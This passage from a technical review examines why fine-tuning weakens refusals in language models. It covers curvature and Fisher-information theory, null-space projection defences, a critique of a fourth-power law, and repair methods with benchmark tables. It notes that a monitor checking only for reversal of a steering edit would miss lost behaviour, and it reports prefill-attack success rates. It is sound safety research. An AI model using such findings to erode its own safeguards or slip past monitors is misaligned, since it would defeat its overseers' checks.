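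Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that misalignment gradually returned with more passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the new mechanism producing it was already present at or before that layer. A second search found other features at layer 20 that could control the behaviour, and penalising these along with the original set kept misalignment lower.

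Fine-tuning can also restore a model's earlier behaviour without reversing the weight change that altered it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering direction built into their weights. Further fine-tuning sometimes removed much of the steered behaviour, but it restored on average only 0.4% of the original weights along that direction, and never more than 2%. The updates affected the direction 2.9 times as strongly as a random one, but they were nearly orthogonal to the change that would have undone the edit. A monitor that checked only for a reversal of the edit would therefore have missed the loss of the steered behaviour.

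The chosen direction may also affect behaviours it was not meant to control. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) added a "hallucination" direction during fine-tuning so that the weights would not need to learn the trait. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score remained at 77.3%. The training data had weakened refusals, so steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. Each setting had only one run, but the same pattern appeared in three models. On XSTest, the 7B model still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of unsafe requests, so the large drop on HarmBench did not mean that the model had regained its refusals in general.

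## Curvature: why an update that starts harmless can become harmful

Fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusals even though SafeGrad's gradient conflict on such data is near zero. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute this to curvature, which is how a loss's slope changes as the weights move. A fine-tuning gradient that starts orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety can turn towards them later. They also argue that null-space defences fail for this reason, but their theorem covers only training without projection.

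### Fisher information and the safety loss

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals. The safety loss is the amount by which this average falls during fine-tuning. They assume that the chat model already matches the ideal answers exactly, so the safety loss starts at a minimum with a slope of zero. For a small weight change Δ,

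safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over safety prompts x and answers y that the model generates, where s is the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the weights. For a unit vector v, vᵀFv is the average squared slope of the log-probability along v, so a large value means that a small step along v changes the model's answers a lot. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.

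Moving n weights a distance η in a random direction causes an expected safety loss of η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues. This is tiny for a model with billions of weights and only a few large eigenvalues. The estimate does not apply to real fine-tuning, because its updates are not random and do not follow a straight line.

Researchers had already linked forgetting to curvature. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) bounds forgetting using the largest curvature and the distance the weights move, but notes that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) suggests that models may forget safety tasks more than other tasks because curvature is higher after safety training.

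### Three conditions and a fourth power

The theory of Springer and colleagues adds an account of how training reaches the sensitive subspace in the first place. It requires three conditions at the starting weights:

1. A few directions carry nearly all the curvature. The d largest eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and the rest add up to at most a small number ε.
2. The fine-tuning gradient g starts almost orthogonal to the sensitive subspace. If P projects onto that subspace, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
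3. The gradient turns towards the subspace as the weights move. In symbols, ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and γ is a positive number.

The product (∇g)g gives the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous, with t equal to the number of steps times the learning rate. The weights have then moved by

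−tg + ½t²(∇g)g + O(t³)

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³ when t is small. The first term hardly enters the sensitive subspace, by the second condition. The second term does enter it, by the third condition, so the drift into the subspace grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of the drift and therefore grows as t⁴, at a rate of about γ²t⁴/8 if the other terms are negligible. Doubling the length of training would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden collapse.

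### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.5xy and the safety loss is 50y². The fine-tuning gradient is

(−1 + 0.5y, 0.5x)

which is (−1, 0) at the start, so the first step raises x and leaves y unchanged. The safety gradient is zero there, and a check for conflict finds nothing. Once x is positive, though, the second entry of the fine-tuning gradient is positive too, and training starts to push y down. Since x ≈ t, the result is y ≈ −0.25t², and the safety loss is about 3.125t⁴. That comes to 0.0003 at t = 0.1 and 0.005 at t = 0.2.

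If a defence removes the y-component from every update, y and the safety loss stay at zero while x keeps moving. Gradient surgery with a fresh safety gradient would also stop the drift almost immediately, as in the earlier A-GEM example.

The table includes three variations. In one, the defence removes a slightly wrong direction, (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1). In the other two, the safety loss has the same curvature at the start, but its valley of safe weights bends either away from the training path or along it.

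| Safety loss | Removed from every update | Loss at t = 0.1 | Loss at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50y² | Nothing | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 50y² | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 50y² | (0.1, 1) | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 50(y − 0.25x²)² | (0, 1) | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| 50(y + 0.25x²)² | Nothing | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

### How much of this survives projection

If every update avoids a fixed subspace, the total movement inside that subspace is zero, however strongly the fine-tuning loss curves. The projection must be applied after the optimiser has modified the gradient, as in Adam-NSCL. GuardSpace computes its projector once and applies it throughout training, and Peng and colleagues do the same with the weight constraint in CWAC. Springer and colleagues write that null-space defences deal only with the start of training and that curvature will bend the weights back into the sensitive subspace "unless projections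 are continuously updated", but their theorem covers training that follows the full gradient −g, with no projection.

Projection therefore removes the drift that the theorem describes, but the sensitive subspace can still rotate. In the fourth row of the table, the sensitive direction is (0, 1) at the start and (−0.5x, 1) once x has grown. Removing only (0, 1) results in exactly as much damage as training without projection, shown in the first row. Recomputing the direction at every short step would keep the loss close to zero, so updating projections is good advice even though the theorem does not establish it. In their appendix, Springer and colleagues treat rotation as a correction to the drift, but projection removes that drift, which makes rotation one of the main dangers. Rotation may also explain why OGPSA failed to protect factual accuracy when its directions were never refreshed.

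Errors in estimating the subspace can do harm sooner. Removing (0.1, 1), which is about six degrees off the correct direction, lets y change from the first step. At t = 0.1 the safety loss is 16 times as high as it would be without projection, although by about t = 0.4 the loss without projection would be higher.

Exact null-space projection avoids the rotation problem on the recorded inputs. By the induction proof, the network's outputs on those inputs never change, so any loss computed from those outputs stays the same too. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) proves that, for a single layer, every weight change in the null space of the recorded inputs is also in the null space of the loss curvature, but the reverse need not hold. Allowing directions that are flat only at the starting weights gives the update more freedom but weakens the guarantee. Rotation and missed directions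 still matter for safety defences in practice, because these defences use approximate null spaces and the model receives prompts that were not recorded.

The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. It subtracts the error in the quadratic formula for the safety loss from a term in t⁴, but that error can be as large as a multiple of t³. For small t, the error can exceed the t⁴ term, so the proof does not show that any damage occurs. The last row of the table is a counterexample that meets all three conditions. Its valley of safe weights bends the same way as the training path, and the safety loss grows only as t⁸. The law does hold when the safety loss is exactly quadratic, as in the first row. Damage by this route is therefore possible, and perhaps common, but the three conditions do not guarantee it.

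### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their account on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check whether the curvature is concentrated, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, compressed each module's gradients to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and built F from the compressed gradients. A few of F's eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Part of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues.

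They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the final weight change, compressed the same way. The score is roughly twice the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. The next table gives each model's harmful score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 520 AdvBench prompts.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
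| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 at random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 at random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

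Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the explicitly harmful data than for the summaries and the two random samples. The chosen Alpaca set did a lot of damage, but its overlap did not stand out. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. The mathematics examples count as benign, yet they raised Qwen's harmful score to 3.42, nearly as high as the chosen Alpaca set did. The overlap score groups them with the harmless data, so it sorts datasets by label better than by the harm they cause.

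The overlap score did not clearly track harm under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so F from the original model no longer describes which directions are sensitive. This would limit the score's usefulness, since most of the safety defences work with LoRA.

The overlap score also quadruples when an update doubles in length without changing direction, so it may partly reflect how far each dataset moved the weights. A developer can compute the score before testing the model's safety, but only after training, because the calculation uses the finished weight change.

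No experiment tracks the safety loss over time to test for fourth-power growth, measures the third condition, or tries a projection defence. Springer and colleagues consider the second-order calculation to require too much compute for now. But the third condition needs only the product (∇g)g, which a researcher could estimate by comparing the gradient before and after one small step.

### Measurements of first-order and second-order effects

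In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) show more directly where first-order estimates break down. For individual facts in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. They nudged the weights along eight directions and used the resulting changes in the margins to predict the effects of other small nudges. In the main tests, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of at least 0.974.

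Five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on this accurate local model nevertheless failed. In the smallest model, forgetting one fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest on which Su and Zhang had validated the predictions. They then derived limits on the probability of forgetting. A version that left out changes in the model's responses during training failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. For all 34 facts involved, the possible effect of those changes was at least as large as the fact's distance from being forgotten. A version that included the changes never failed, but it could certify fewer facts as safe from forgetting.

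Most facts that met this warning sign survived, so it shows where a first-order guarantee is unreliable but does not predict forgetting. The runs lasted only 40 to 80 steps and used LoRA with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps. First-order guarantees may therefore be unreliable in safety fine-tuning, which often uses AdamW.

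*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* splits forgetting into a first-order (slope) term and a second-order (curvature) term, the same terms that Lanzillotta and colleagues use. The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, then trained it further on its original pre-training data and computed both terms at each step of this second phase. The curvature term became more important as the share of fine-tuning data in the first phase's mixture rose, because the loss became sharper along the directions that the later training used. Later training could therefore erase the fine-tuned behaviour even when the two gradients did not conflict. This mechanism differs from the drift in Springer and colleagues' theorem because the curvature is in the loss for the behaviour being forgotten, and a single step can do damage without the new gradient changing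 direction. Since the experiment tested the loss of a newly trained behaviour in a very small model, it supports the general idea of curvature-driven forgetting more than any particular claim about refusals.

Curvature estimates become less reliable over long distances. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares the quadratic estimate with the actual loss on pre-training data after fine-tuning on code. The estimate was usually too high, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. Extrapolating a fourth-power law from the first few steps to a whole run could also overestimate the damage.

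Guo and colleagues measured how curvature changed during benign fine-tuning. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix in the last layer's output projection was 11.2 times its original value, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. A projector built from the original model could therefore fail to match the directions that are now sensitive, though a larger eigenvalue does not by itself mean that the direction has rotated.

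The rise may also be a result of the model refusing less reliably. Guo and colleagues computed the matrix from gradients on fixed refusals rather than on the model's own answers. These gradients are small while the model refuses reliably and grow when it stops, whatever the reason. This does not explain why the rise appeared only in the last layers. To show that those layers cause the change, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that activation feeds directly into the choice of the first word, so the figure would have been high for almost any cause.

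Their results also show that gradient conflict affects how much damage occurs. In one Llama model, 100 low-conflict examples led to 54.2% unsafe answers, compared with 83.0% for random examples. With a second method of choosing examples, the low-conflict set led to more unsafe answers than the random set in one of three models. But even the low-conflict sets all led to more than 52% unsafe answers.

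Limiting the update with LoRA helped most in short runs. After training on 100 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 75.4% of harmful prompts with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 71.2% and 44.8%. This is consistent with harm building up as the weights move further from their starting values, but any explanation based on accumulated drift would predict the same.

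### An explanation based on the model's answers

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain fragile refusals through the distribution of the model's answers. They define safety as the probability s that the model gives a safe answer. In their simplest case, s changes at a rate proportional to

s(1 − s)(rebound + drive)

The drive measures how much more the new training data resembles the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The rebound comes from the model's existing answers and is

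−s × (concentration of safe answers) + (1 − s) × (concentration of unsafe answers)

where concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual answers within each group. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten options. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the rebound is only −0.08. Repetitive safety training should therefore wear off faster.

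Huang and colleagues tested this by giving base models safety training at four levels of variety and then fine-tuning them on other data. Among models that started equally safe, those with the most repetitive training lost their safe behaviour fastest, even when the new data was the harmless Alpaca set. Models that had lost it also regained it faster if their earlier safety training had been longer. These results match the theory's predictions, but the experiments did not measure the two forces directly. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and assumes the way training on one example affects another stays fairly stable.

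A sudden collapse is consistent with both this theory and the fourth-power law. If the forces in Huang and colleagues' formula are constant and negative, the share of unsafe answers grows exponentially from a low starting point, which also looks like a long stable period followed by rapid failure. An experiment could distinguish the two theories by changing the curvature coupling while keeping the variety of answers fixed, or the other way round. Both theories may be partly right. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* proposes a third possibility, that training history sets the direction of drift. Exact null-space projection would still protect recorded prompts under Huang and colleagues' theory.

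### Remedies that use curvature

CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues' model-editing method, removes the high-curvature directions of a general-ability loss from every update. It uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian built from output gradients, and a measure of change whose slope is zero at the starting weights. Unlike Springer and colleagues' main analysis, it therefore does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss. Ikram and colleagues report an average drop of less than 1% on general benchmarks. Once they had computed the curvature, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one GPU. CrispEdit is this fast because it reuses the curvature from the original weights, which also means that it handles second-order harm near the start but does not follow a rotating subspace.

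Two safety methods update their estimates as training proceeds. According to Kim and colleagues, SafeAnchor updates a Fisher-based safety subspace after successive fine-tuning tasks. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) penalises changes in safety-related activations and recalculates the weight on each direction every 50 steps. The paper calls these weights Fisher information, but they are averages of squared activations, which measure how strongly the model uses a direction rather than how sensitive its answers are to changes along that direction.

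Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, use curvature to repair a model after fine-tuning instead of protecting it during training. Their update is

Δ = H⁻¹g_h

where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and H is an approximate Hessian of the loss on the data whose performance should stay the same. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where the retained loss curves sharply. If g_h is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 100 and 1, the update is (0.01, 1). The method makes harmful answers less likely while spending most of its movement where the fine-tuned skill is least sensitive. It repeats the repair three times and recomputes the curvature each time.

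The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 382 AdvBench prompts after LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. Bach and colleagues did not report Safe LoRA for Qwen.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 25.5 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | – | 0.0 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Curvature-based repair | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

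After the repair, all three models were at least as accurate on school mathematics as they were after plain LoRA. The repair was less complete after full fine-tuning, where it cut harmful answers from 42.0% to 10.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% on Llama-2-7B. It also gave limited protection when an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer. That attack had a 63.0% success rate on the repaired Llama-3.1 model, compared with 78.4% after plain LoRA and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

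Bach and colleagues argue that repair is possible because fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content largely intact. Across harmful examples, the losses before and after fine-tuning had correlations between 0.85 and 0.99. This can be consistent with the 11.2-fold increase that Guo and colleagues measured, because a correlation ignores scale. If every curvature rose by the same factor, the correlation would still be 1. Refusals can also weaken when the correlation is high. The Llama-3.1 model with a correlation of 0.995 after LoRA was the one that answered a quarter of the harmful prompts. The correlations are better evidence that the damage is easy to reverse, which Guo and colleagues also found. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero.
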